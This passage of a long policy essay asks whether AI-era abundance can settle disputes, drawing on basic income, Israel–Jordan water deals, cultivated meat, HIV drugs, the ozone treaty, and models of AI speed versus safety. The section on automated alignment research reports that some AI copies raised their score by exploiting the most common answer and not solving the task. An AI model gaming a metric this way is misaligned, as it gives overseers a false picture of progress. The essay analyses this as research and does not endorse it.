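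Collecting even a small tax from the richest people may be difficult. The University of Technology Sydney's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance?* (2026) cites the economist Gabriel Zucman's findings that the ultra-rich pay 2% in income tax and that income tax "vanishes at the top of the pyramid" in every country with data. Capital gains taxes have a similar weakness, because in most countries owners pay them only when they sell. A founder whose shares rise from $1 billion to $100 billion may owe nothing while he keeps them.

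Compensating displaced workers could be hardest early on, if AI replaces people without producing much more than they did. Suppose a company replaces an engineer who costs $200,000 a year with AI that costs $190,000. The company saves $10,000, while she loses her whole salary. Patel adds that a government would find it politically hard to justify sending her $200,000 a year when many people with jobs earn far less. Trammell thinks this period would be short, because technology good enough to replace that many people would probably also make the economy grow quickly.

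Imas worries more about slow losses than sudden ones. American telephone companies took about 20 years to replace their operators after the technology became available, and many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work. A jump in unemployment of two or three percentage points might produce an emergency response, as Covid did, but a slow decline in wages might never seem urgent enough to prompt one.

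Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that mass payments would cause the joblessness they are meant to address. Machines have been replacing workers for about 300 years, yet the number of jobs has kept rising. When AI made translation cheaper, people bought more of it. Some translators left the profession, but many moved into legal and medical work or used AI to work faster. Reason warns that if the government paid people generously, many might stay at home instead of finding their next job.

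The evidence on whether basic income discourages work is more mixed than Reason suggests. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found only small reductions in work. But most trials offer modest sums for a few years, so they can't show what people would do with a high income for life. Reason's objection is strongest while there are still jobs for people to do. If machines could do everything, people working less would do little harm. Job growth also doesn't guarantee good wages, as the telephone operators found.

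### Promises, and the people they leave out

According to Growiec and colleagues, no country had permanently adopted a universal basic income by mid-September 2026. None of the developers' schemes appears to have become law by early October. OpenAI was still funding research on its ideas in August, when it announced grants to 14 independent projects to test, challenge and develop them (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

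Alaska has the best-known small precedent. Since 1982 it has used an investment fund built from oil revenue to pay nearly every resident a yearly dividend, in recent decades usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis. Alaskans could at least vote him out, and most had other income. People who lived entirely on such a payment would have much more to lose, particularly if the government no longer needed their work, as L Rudolf L fears. Mowshowitz describes support for people without any leverage as charity, even when it comes from the state.

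Owning shares might be safer than relying on government payments, because a government would have to take the shares away but could erode the payments just by not raising them. But if the state holds the shares on everyone's behalf, as in OpenAI's fund, it still decides how much to pay out.

The American proposals would also pay only Americans. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to a system that runs in Texas, and neither Musk's federal cheques nor OpenAI's fund would give her anything. She might get cheap medical advice and software, but she would still have to pay for food and rent.

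Her country could also lose its main route to prosperity. Trammell and Patel note that for about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines that made their underused workers much more productive. If machines could run without workers, that advantage would disappear. Income from minerals is unlikely to make up for the loss soon, because natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

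Growiec and colleagues point out that the usual statistics could mislead here. If the profits from AI go abroad, inequality within a poorer country may fall because it has fewer rich owners of its own, even though the country as a whole receives less.

The Philippine government can tax what an AI company sells in the Philippines, even though it can't tax the company's data centre in Texas. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues discuss would base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales, so that moving the hardware wouldn't reduce what they owed. That might work well in a country with many paying customers, but it would raise much less where those customers had already lost their jobs to AI.

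## Does new science settle disputes? Water, meat, medicine and the ozone layer

A tax on AI companies takes money from some people and gives it to others, so its supporters have to win a political fight to pass it. A discovery might make that fight unnecessary, as when the town's architect finds a way to put a clinic underneath a park. Hassabis hopes AI will make many discoveries like that.

Scientists have already found ways to turn seawater into drinking water, grow meat without slaughtering an animal, keep people with HIV alive for decades, and run refrigerators without damaging the ozone layer. Each technique seemed to spare people a painful choice, but the disputes turned out very differently from case to case.

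### Water from the sea

Hassabis thinks countries could stop treating water as zero-sum if cheap clean energy powered desalination. The engineering mostly supports him. A modern plant forces seawater through very fine membranes, using about 3 to 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre of fresh water. Energy typically makes up a third to a half of the cost, so free electricity would make the water much cheaper, though somebody would still have to pay for the plant and the pipes.

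Israel is a good test because its desalinated water is already cheap. It opened its first large plant, at Ashkelon, in 2005 and now gets most of its drinking water from the sea. In 2020 the winning bid for a newer plant, Sorek B, was about 41 cents per cubic metre. At that price, the water for a person who uses 150 litres a day at home costs about $22 a year.

Neighbouring Jordan has only about 100 cubic metres of water per person per year for all purposes, according to The National's *Israeli water supplies to Jordan drop by half* (2026). Israel supplies Jordan with 50 million cubic metres a year under their 1994 peace treaty. In 2021 Israel agreed to sell it another 50 million, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Signs Deal to Double Water Supply to Jordan*. The New Arab reported that Jordan later asked for an extra 80 million and a five-year extension.

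The two countries also planned a larger exchange that would have given each something it lacked. Jordan has empty, sunny land, and Israel has a long coast near its cities. Jordan would have exported power from 600 megawatts of solar capacity to Israel in exchange for 200 million cubic metres of desalinated water a year, according to The Jordan Times' *Gov’t prepares alternative water plan as Israel deal expires*. An Emirati state company would have built the solar plant, and Jordan and the company would have split the $180 million a year from electricity sales, Brookings reported.

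Jordan withdrew in November 2023, a few weeks after the war in Gaza began. In *The Limits of Depoliticized Water–Energy Diplomacy*, Abu-Zreig and Hussein (2025) argue that the engineering was sound but the deal treated a political conflict as a technical problem. Many Jordanians opposed any cooperation with Israel while it occupied Palestinian land. The plan would also have made Jordan depend on a few plants and pipelines that Israel controlled. Abu-Zreig and Hussein compare this dependence to the neck of an hourglass, where whoever controls the narrow point can pressure everyone below it.

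That worry soon looked reasonable. When the 2021 agreement ran out, Israel extended it by only six months, according to ynet, and it has not supplied the extra water since November 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel conditions Jordan water supply on softened rhetoric, fueling new crisis* reports that Israel wants milder criticism from Jordan in return. Perspectives Med's *Guerre de l’eau* reports that Israeli officials cited the need to protect reserves after an exceptional drought, but added that "warmer" relations would help.

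The drought may have mattered, but scarcity alone can't explain the dispute. At Sorek B's price, 50 million cubic metres would cost about $20 million a year to produce, far less than 0.01% of Israel's national output, and Jordan was paying for the water. Bostrom and colleagues hoped that a rich state would share when sharing cost it almost nothing. Sharing cost very little here, but that also made withholding the water a cheap way to pressure a country that badly needed it.

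Desalination has still done some good here. The Israeli research institute INSS (2024) called water an exceptional success in the two countries' relations. The treaty's original 50 million cubic metres kept flowing after the extra supply stopped, and RUSI's *The Resource Politics of Cold Peace* notes that the peace treaty remains intact. An argument about renewing a contract is a great improvement on the 1960s, when Israel and Syria exchanged fire over plans to divert the headwaters of the Jordan River.

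In response, Jordan plans to build its own plant at Aqaba, on the Red Sea. From late 2030 it would supply 300 million cubic metres a year, about 40% of the country's drinking water, according to ynet's *'Using water as political bargaining chip doesn't serve peace'*. Construction would cost $5.8 billion. Spread over 30 years at 5% interest, that is about $1.26 per cubic metre before electricity, or three times the full price of water from Sorek B. Much of the difference is what Jordan would pay for independence, because the water has to travel about 450 kilometres to Amman.

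Cheap energy would help Jordan more than it would help Israel. Amman is high above the sea, and lifting a cubic metre of water by 1,000 metres takes at least 2.7 kilowatt-hours, nearly as much as removing the salt. But Jordan could also save water without new science. About 41% of its drinking water is lost to leaks and illegal connections, and farming uses about half of the country's water while producing less than 5% of its output, according to i24NEWS's *الملك عبد الله الثاني يراهن على استقلال الأردن مائياً*. Fixing the pipes might save more water than Israel is withholding, though some of the "lost" water goes to people who don't pay for it.

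The Palestinians have gained less. Israel sells them more water than it did in the 1990s, but a 1995 agreement gave Israel an effective veto over new wells in the West Bank through a Joint Water Committee. Critics accuse the committee of preserving the imbalance. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem found that in 2020 Palestinians in the West Bank used about 82 litres per person a day, while Israelis used 247. More desalination doesn't settle who owns the aquifer under the West Bank or who may drill there.

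Gaza has a coast, but desalination also needs electricity. The territory's largest plant relied on a power line from Israel. When Israel cut the power in March 2025, the plant's daily output fell from about 18,000 cubic metres to 2,500, according to UNICEF.

### Plants that an enemy can hit

A desalination plant also gives an enemy a new target. On 8 March 2026, during the war the United States and Israel had launched against Iran, an Iranian drone damaged a plant in Bahrain. *Iran's strike on Bahrain desalination plant brings Gulf water security into focus* (Gnana, 2026) reports that Iran had just accused the United States of hitting a plant on Qeshm Island and cutting off water to 30 villages. The American military denied it.

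The attacks grew worse in July. Kuwait gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination (Hammerschlag, 2026, *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant*). By 21 July, its government had reported strikes on power and water plants for four days in a row (Naharnet, 2026, *Kuwait says Iran hit several power, water plants on Monday*). American strikes also hit an electricity and desalination plant in southern Iran.

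War on the Rocks' *Cheap Drones, Dry Taps* estimates that a few drones costing $50,000 to $75,000 each could cut off water to hundreds of thousands of people. Qatar appears to store less than a week's supply. Kuwait doesn't seem to have rationed water in July, so its air defences and emergency plans apparently worked. Abu Dhabi has pumped desalinated water into an aquifer that can reportedly hold 90 days' supply for the city.

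None of these countries went to war over water. Without desalination, Kuwait could support only a small part of its present population. The plants made life in the desert much better, but they also gave Kuwaitis something new to lose in a quarrel unrelated to water. Cheaper energy would probably lead other dry countries to depend on similar plants.

### Meat without slaughter

Many people like eating meat but dislike what happens to the animals. Cultivated meat could end that conflict. Companies grow it in tanks of nutrients from a small sample of an animal's cells. In June 2023 the US Department of Agriculture let two companies, UPSIDE Foods and GOOD Meat, sell cultivated chicken.

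Florida and Alabama banned its sale less than a year later. Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska followed in 2025, and Indiana and Texas each suspended sales for two years. At least seven states have banned or suspended sales of a product that almost none of their residents had tasted.

Some politicians supported the bans to protect farmers. Nebraska's governor, Jim Pillen, who built a large pig-farming business, presented the ban as a defence of the state's agriculture. Others appealed to a way of life. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, promised to "save our beef" from a global elite who he said wanted people to eat meat from a petri dish. Supporters also questioned whether the meat was safe, although federal regulators had already reviewed it.

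Economic and moral objections to cultivated meat need different responses. Suppose cultivated meat saves each of a valley's 1,000 families $50 a year but costs each of its five ranches $8,000. The valley gains $10,000 overall, but a rancher has far more reason to lobby the governor than a family does. In principle, the families could pay the ranchers $40,000 and still save money. But the payment would not satisfy a voter who thinks growing meat in a tank is wrong in itself.

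UPSIDE sued Florida in August 2024. In April 2025 a federal judge rejected its argument that federal food law overrode the ban, but let it pursue a claim that the state was unconstitutionally protecting local farmers from out-of-state competitors. In September 2025 UPSIDE and Wildtype, which makes cultivated salmon, sued Texas as well. These cases concern which level of government may decide whether the meat can be sold, and whether states may shield their own producers. A win for the companies would put the meat back on sale without persuading its opponents to approve of it.

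An optimist can fairly reply that the technology isn't finished. Cultivated meat is still expensive and scarce. If it cost half as much as beef and tasted the same, a ban would be much harder to defend. Some ranchers also opposed Nebraska's ban because they were happy to compete.

Cheaper cultivated meat could also start a fiercer dispute. Most animal advocates now ask people to eat less meat or treat animals better. If every shop sold a perfect substitute, more of them might demand a ban on slaughter. The planner imagined by Bostrom and colleagues similarly gave up factory farming once doing so required little sacrifice. Ranchers would then face losing their livelihoods to a legal ban, and people who see hunting or raising cattle as part of a good life would have more reason to resist. A fiercer dispute would fit the survey evidence that richer voters give moral issues somewhat more weight.

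### The same pills at a thirtieth of the price

Nearly everyone wants people with HIV to live, so medicine should be an easier case than meat. In 1996 researchers showed that a combination of three drugs could control the virus. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half the following year.

The drugs cost at least $10,000 per patient per year, and most people with HIV lived in Africa. At the end of 2003, the World Health Organization estimated that only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment, or 2% of those who needed it. By the end of 2006, a decade after the breakthrough, 28% were receiving it. Amodei guesses that half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years. HIV treatment spread more slowly than that, even though the disease was killing about two million people a year.

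Competition did more than new chemistry to bring down the price of HIV drugs. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered Médecins Sans Frontières a combination of three HIV drugs for $350 per patient per year, about a thirtieth of the price in rich countries. Cipla could do this because India didn't then grant patents on medicines themselves. At the time, 39 drug companies were suing South Africa over a law that would make cheaper medicines easier to obtain. They dropped the case in April 2001 after worldwide protests.

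The companies' concern had some basis. If nobody could charge more for a drug than the pills cost to make, few investors would pay for the research. But poor countries provided very little of the industry's revenue, so the industry could allow cheap copies there and still earn most of its profits elsewhere. The companies worried that the copies, or the expectation of low prices, would spread to rich countries.

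Cheap pills didn't end the dispute over treatment in South Africa, where President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS and his government delayed treatment. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005. Activists had to go to court to make the government give pregnant women a drug that its manufacturer had offered for free.

Large-scale treatment came when donors such as the Global Fund and PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, began paying for generic drugs. By 2024, 31.6 million of the world's 40.8 million people with HIV were receiving treatment, according to the UN's AIDS agency. The discovery made this possible, but about ten years of avoidable deaths passed before treatment became widely available, and making it so took protests, lawsuits and large sums of foreign aid.

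Lenacapavir shows how much people have learned since then. One injection every six months prevents HIV almost completely. In a trial of young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it became infected. American regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025, and its maker, Gilead, set a list price of $28,218 a year.

This time the cheap version didn't have to wait for a court case, because Gilead had already licensed six companies to make generic copies for 120 poorer countries. In September 2025 two of them agreed with donors to sell the drug from 2027 for about $40 a year, roughly one 700th of the American price. Until then, donors planned to buy Gilead's own version for up to two million people over three years. Eswatini and Zambia received the first doses in November 2025, five months after the American approval.

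Some old disputes remain. Gilead's licences leave out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although people in all four countries took part in the trials. PEPFAR, which the Trump administration scaled back in 2025, chose to focus on pregnant and breastfeeding women. Critics object that this neglects gay men and sex workers, who often face the highest risk. Governments must still decide who gets even a nearly perfect drug first, and some disapprove of the people who need it.

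### The refrigerators that stopped harming the sky

The ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, is the optimists' best example. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. People seemed to have to choose between refrigeration and protection from skin cancer.

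In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out, which rich countries largely completed by 1996, and almost nobody misses CFCs now. Countries have eliminated almost 99% of the substances the protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

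The substitutes for CFCs mostly came after the rules restricting them, so invention alone did not end the conflict. DuPont, the largest producer, largely stopped researching alternatives around 1980 because they would cost more and it doubted that governments would restrict CFCs. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The economist Eugénie Dugoua later found that patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes increased sharply after the Montreal Protocol, compared with work on other pollutants.

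DuPont's position makes sense. Suppose CFCs cost $1 a kilogram and a safer chemical would cost $3. No refrigerator maker will choose the safer one while its rivals use the cheaper one, so no chemical company will spend $100 million developing it. Once a government announces that CFC production will stop, the first company with a substitute can expect customers, so companies have a reason to develop one.

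Governments could agree partly because the damage threatened their own citizens. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits at more than $1 trillion even if no other country joined, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. Countries rarely gain this much from acting alone on an international problem.

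The protocol also changed the incentives for countries that might have stayed out. Members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Suppose switching away from CFCs costs a country 5 units, and losing this trade costs it half a unit per member. When there are 4 members, staying out costs 2 units, so the country stays out. When there are 20, staying out costs 10, so it joins, and its joining raises the cost of staying out for the next country. Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply and a fund that paid their added costs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

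CFC producers had less to fear from substitutes than ranchers do from cultivated meat. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and its chemists were well placed to make the replacements. A rancher with 500 cattle can't easily switch to growing meat in steel tanks.

Where an established group did expect to lose, the protocol worked more slowly. American strawberry growers relied on methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, and found the alternatives worse or more expensive. The US government obtained exemptions for them for more than a decade after the official phase-out in 2005. Many of the replacements for CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to negotiate another agreement, in Kigali in 2016, to reduce them.

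### What made the difference

| Technique | Did people want the same end? | Did it threaten an established group? | Who controlled access? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desalination (Israel and Jordan) | Both wanted water, but not the same political settlement | Hardly anyone | Israel | Years of cooperation, then a dispute over the extra supply |
| Cultivated meat | No | Ranchers | State governments | Bans before most people could buy it |
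| HIV treatment | Mostly | Drug companies feared for their prices | Patent holders, then generic makers and donors | Wide access after a long and deadly delay |
| CFC substitutes | Yes | Producers, who could sell the substitutes | Several competing firms under common rules | The dispute largely ended |

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and other technologies might show a different pattern. In these four, though, the size of the scientific achievement explains little about how they turned out. HIV treatment was at least as impressive as a new refrigerant, but it took much longer to reach the people who needed it.

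People can change some of these conditions. Generic manufacturers broke the drug companies' control over price, and Jordan will have its own water supply if it finishes the plant at Aqaba. A government can compensate ranchers, as the ozone fund compensated poorer countries. Getting people to want the same goal is much harder. Cheap fusion power could mean Jordan no longer has to ask Israel for water, but the two countries would still disagree about the West Bank.

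## Does abundance remove the choice between speed and safety?

HIV treatment reached Africa too late for millions of people, and anyone who expects AI to produce other lifesaving discoveries has good reason to want them soon. But a developer that rushes has less time to check whether its systems are safe, and some researchers fear that an unsafe system could kill everyone.

People who want to press ahead with AI make three arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that if AI is delayed, people will die whom it could have saved. The second is that growth makes societies rich enough to pay for safety, and the third is that capable AI will do the safety research itself. Those who make the first argument accept that there is a choice between speed and safety, and think speed should usually win. Only the second and third are reasons to think abundance could remove the choice.

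### What a year of delay costs

In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). He also thinks medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023).

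Fortune's writer reasonably asked whether anybody was seriously proposing to slow down AI in medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. Andreessen's argument that slowing AI would cause deaths works only if the cures depend on the dangerous systems. A government could slow the largest general-purpose systems while leaving a tool like AlphaFold alone.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the common comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

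He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would have about 1,400, because medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 is then more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

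Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. People could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk of extinction starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months.

That short wait depends heavily on a simplification. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. But he also says that about 170,000 people die every day, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people face a low risk of dying for decades and then a steeply rising one. With the actual death rate, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years, by which time the risk from AI would have fallen to about 6%. The wait would be slightly shorter if the formula allowed for today's population growing older. His more elaborate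 models start from the same 2.5%, so they probably overstate the harm of waiting too.

Bostrom would move quickly until a system is ready, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He counts only the interests of people alive now. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and says he has set aside the aim of minimising extinction risk for its own sake. Someone who put that aim first would probably accept far less risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

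The best date to launch superintelligence also differs from person to person. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. An 85-year-old has roughly a one in ten chance of dying during that year, so waiting lowers her chance of seeing the new medicine from 90% to about 83%. A 20-year-old has less than a one in a thousand chance of dying, so waiting raises his from 90% to about 92%. Bostrom expects sick, poor and unhappy people to have reason to favour an early launch too. Superintelligence can launch on only one date, so no amount of wealth could give both the 85-year-old and the 20-year-old the date that suits them.

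### How much risk is more wealth worth?

AI might bring wealth as well as cures. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model to find out how large a gamble that wealth could justify. In the model, people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises income by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. After *T* years, income has grown by a factor of e<sup>0.1*T*</sup>, and the chance that humanity has survived is e<sup>−0.01*T*</sup>.

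Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If each year of using the AI raises income by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, another year is worth the risk until that ratio reaches ten, when the expected loss equals the gain.

How soon the ratio reaches ten depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra income declines. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of income, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. Economists measure the speed of this decline with a number called γ, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. When γ is 2, the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income, and satisfaction has an upper limit. People should then stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk.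 If the AI carried a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, they should never switch it on in either case.

A gamble shows why the ceiling matters so much. Suppose AI will either multiply everyone's income by *G* or kill everyone, and the risk of death is *p*. Let *u*(*c*) be the satisfaction from an income *c* times today's, with life at today's income worth 6 units and death worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − *p*) × *u*(*G*) is more than 6. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for two ways satisfaction might grow with income.

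| Satisfaction from income *c* | Income grows 10-fold | Income grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln *c* (no ceiling) | 28% | 54% |
| 7 − 1/*c* (ceiling of 7) | 13% | 14% |

Moving from 10-fold to 1,000-fold growth justifies an extra 26 percentage points of risk if well-being rises with the logarithm of income, but only about one point if well-being has a ceiling. With a ceiling, people at ten times today's income would already have 6.9 of a possible 7 units of well-being, so infinite wealth could add only 0.1.

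This makes it hard to argue both that abundance will bring peace and that it excuses haste. In the earlier calculation about sharing and seizing, abundance discouraged seizure because people who already had a lot gained little from more. With the ceiling of 7, a party would need a 99.9% chance of success before trying to seize a total of 1,000, compared with 90% in the logarithmic case. But if extra wealth matters so little to people that they have little reason to fight over it, it also justifies very little extra risk. People who value it enough to gamble for the thousandfold economy would also be more tempted to fight over it.

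The 13% shouldn't be taken as a recommendation. The example assumes that incomes would never change without AI, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would multiply them by ten in about 116 years. It also gives everyone the same income. With the ceiling, someone on half the average income could accept a 26% risk for a tenfold rise, while someone on twice the average should accept only about 6%. Jones draws a similar conclusion about rich and poor countries. Extinction would also kill the people who voted against the gamble, so this could become a bitter dispute.

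The example also leaves out gains in lifespan, which change the result more than any amount of money. Jones compares a world that adopts AI and faces a one-time risk of extinction with one that continues to grow by 2% a year. These are the highest risks he finds acceptable.

| How fast wants taper | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
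|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving death rates does far more to justify the gamble than infinite wealth does. In slides from 2025, Jones says that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television, but they do need more years to enjoy the living standards they already have. The value of a longer life doesn't run into the ceiling in the same way. Halving death rates also reduces the same risk that unsafe AI increases, since someone who wants to be alive in 30 years has the same reason to fear dying of cancer as being killed by AI.

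In Jones's model, caring more about the future can make people more or less cautious, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as people give future generations more weight. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and they would accept less risk than his model allows.

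So Andreessen and Bostrom are right to base their case on medicine. But medical progress could also make waiting easier. Bostrom imagines a treatment, developed without superintelligence, that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then spend 50 years making superintelligence safe and lose fewer lives than in ten years at today's death rates.

### Can a rich society afford to be careful?

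Trammell and the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster growth usually makes the long-term future safer. They call the supposed tradeoff between growth and survival "typically illusory".

One argument for speed is that it shortens dangerous periods. A civilisation that has invented terrible weapons but no good defences might run a 1% risk of destroying itself each year. At that rate, it has a 61% chance of surviving until it has defences if they take 50 years to invent, and a 78% chance if they take 25. If it stopped inventing things altogether, it would stay in danger until it destroyed itself.

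The result is different if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than having it. Ten inventions that each carry a 2% risk leave an 82% chance of survival, however fast they arrive. If haste doubled the risk of each one, the chance would drop to 66%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous in such cases. Advanced AI seems to be mainly this kind of case, because many people who fear it worry about what happens when someone first builds it.

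Their other argument is that safety is a luxury. A poor society takes risks because it has urgent uses for its money and less to lose. A rich society gains little from more consumption and has a valuable future to protect, so it spends more on precautions. Risk therefore rises with development and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar pattern for inequality.

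In their model, a planner divides output between consumption and safety. New technology always makes the world more dangerous unless she spends more on safety. They prove that humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if γ is greater than 1, which means that the value of extra consumption falls faster than it would under logarithmic utility. Otherwise, even with the best policy, extra consumption remains too valuable for her to reduce the danger quickly enough.

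They also run a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these figures to make the illustration clear, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

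In the abstract of a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". People can have both faster growth and more safety until growth reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between them. Neither version establishes whether AI developers are above or below that rate today.

If safety is a luxury good, rich countries should already be spending heavily on it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending reduced the risk enough. In most of his scenarios, spending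 at least 1% of GDP a year (roughly $300 billion for the United States) is worthwhile even for people who care nothing about future generations.

In a draft of the same chapter, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%. So a rich country will pay heavily for safety when the danger is visible and its own citizens are dying. By contrast, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risks in 2020. They think this greatly understates the effort, since it omits regulation and work with other aims. Still, the United States could probably have afforded to do more.

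Wealth also leads to spending on safety only if whoever controls the money values safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI-run economy. If the AI's goals became fixed before anyone realised that growth was increasing the danger, the AI might never pay for the precautions that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner would choose.

### Can AI do the safety work?

More funding can't immediately produce experienced safety researchers, but AI might be able to do some of their work. Altman's plan to solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap would be much easier to carry out if AI could do most of the alignment research.

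In his later models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once an advanced system exists. Until then, researchers have to practise on weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, before the easier problems run out. He therefore recommends pausing once the system exists, not earlier.

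*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports some evidence for this. The experiment studied how a weak supervisor can train a stronger student, a problem people will face if AI becomes smarter than they are. The supervisor was a small AI model, and the student was a larger one. A score of 0% meant the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% after a week of trying existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working for five more days and sharing their findings, reached 97%.

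The result is impressive, but Anthropic had picked a problem with an automatic score, and most safety problems don't have one. The winning method also brought no statistically significant improvement on one of the company's full-size models. And some of the copies found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, for example by noticing that the most common answer was usually right. People had to catch this gaming, which is itself the kind of behavior that safety research is supposed to prevent.

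Even if AI could do safety research honestly and well, it might not relieve the time pressure, because it would speed up rivals' work too. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival and needs a year to make its system safe: nine months of research and a three-month test. AI that works ten times as fast would cut the research to about a month, but the test would still take three, so the company would need about four months in all. If the rival had similar AI, it could close the six-month gap in under three weeks. The company would then need more than six times as long as its lead allowed, up from twice as long, even though the work would cost far less.

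### Competition or poverty?

The company in that example has enough money and researchers, but it still has to choose between speed and safety because a rival is close behind. The researcher Carl Shulman made this objection to an early draft of Aschenbrenner's paper, in remarks quoted in a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The draft treated safety policy as a single decision by the whole world about how much consumption to give up. Shulman thinks the fear of falling behind a rival leads people to accept danger no matter how much they consume.

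Whether abundance can ease the pressure in such a race depends on what the developers want. Suppose two developers are equally matched. The winner's system has a 2% chance of killing everyone if it was properly tested and a 10% chance if it wasn't. The winner gets 90% of the resulting wealth and the loser gets 10%. A developer that skips testing is sure to win if its rival tests.

If both developers want as much as possible, each expects 49% of the total when both test (0.98 × 50%). A developer that skips testing while the other tests expects 81% (0.90 × 90%). So both skip, and each expects 45%, less than if both had tested. They would face the same choice if the total were a hundred times larger.

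If each developer's satisfaction is 7 − 1/*c*, abundance does help. With a total of 2, testing together is worth 4.1 units to each, while skipping alone is worth 5.8, so they race. With a total of 1,000, testing together is worth 6.9 and skipping alone only 6.3. Even the loser would get 100, so coming first isn't worth another eight percentage points of risk. But a developer that expects its rival to skip would still do slightly better by skipping too, so each has to believe that the other is testing.

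The optimists could therefore be right about a race for consumer goods in which the loser still does well. A race for control is different, because companies and governments may care about being ahead rather than about the wealth it brings.

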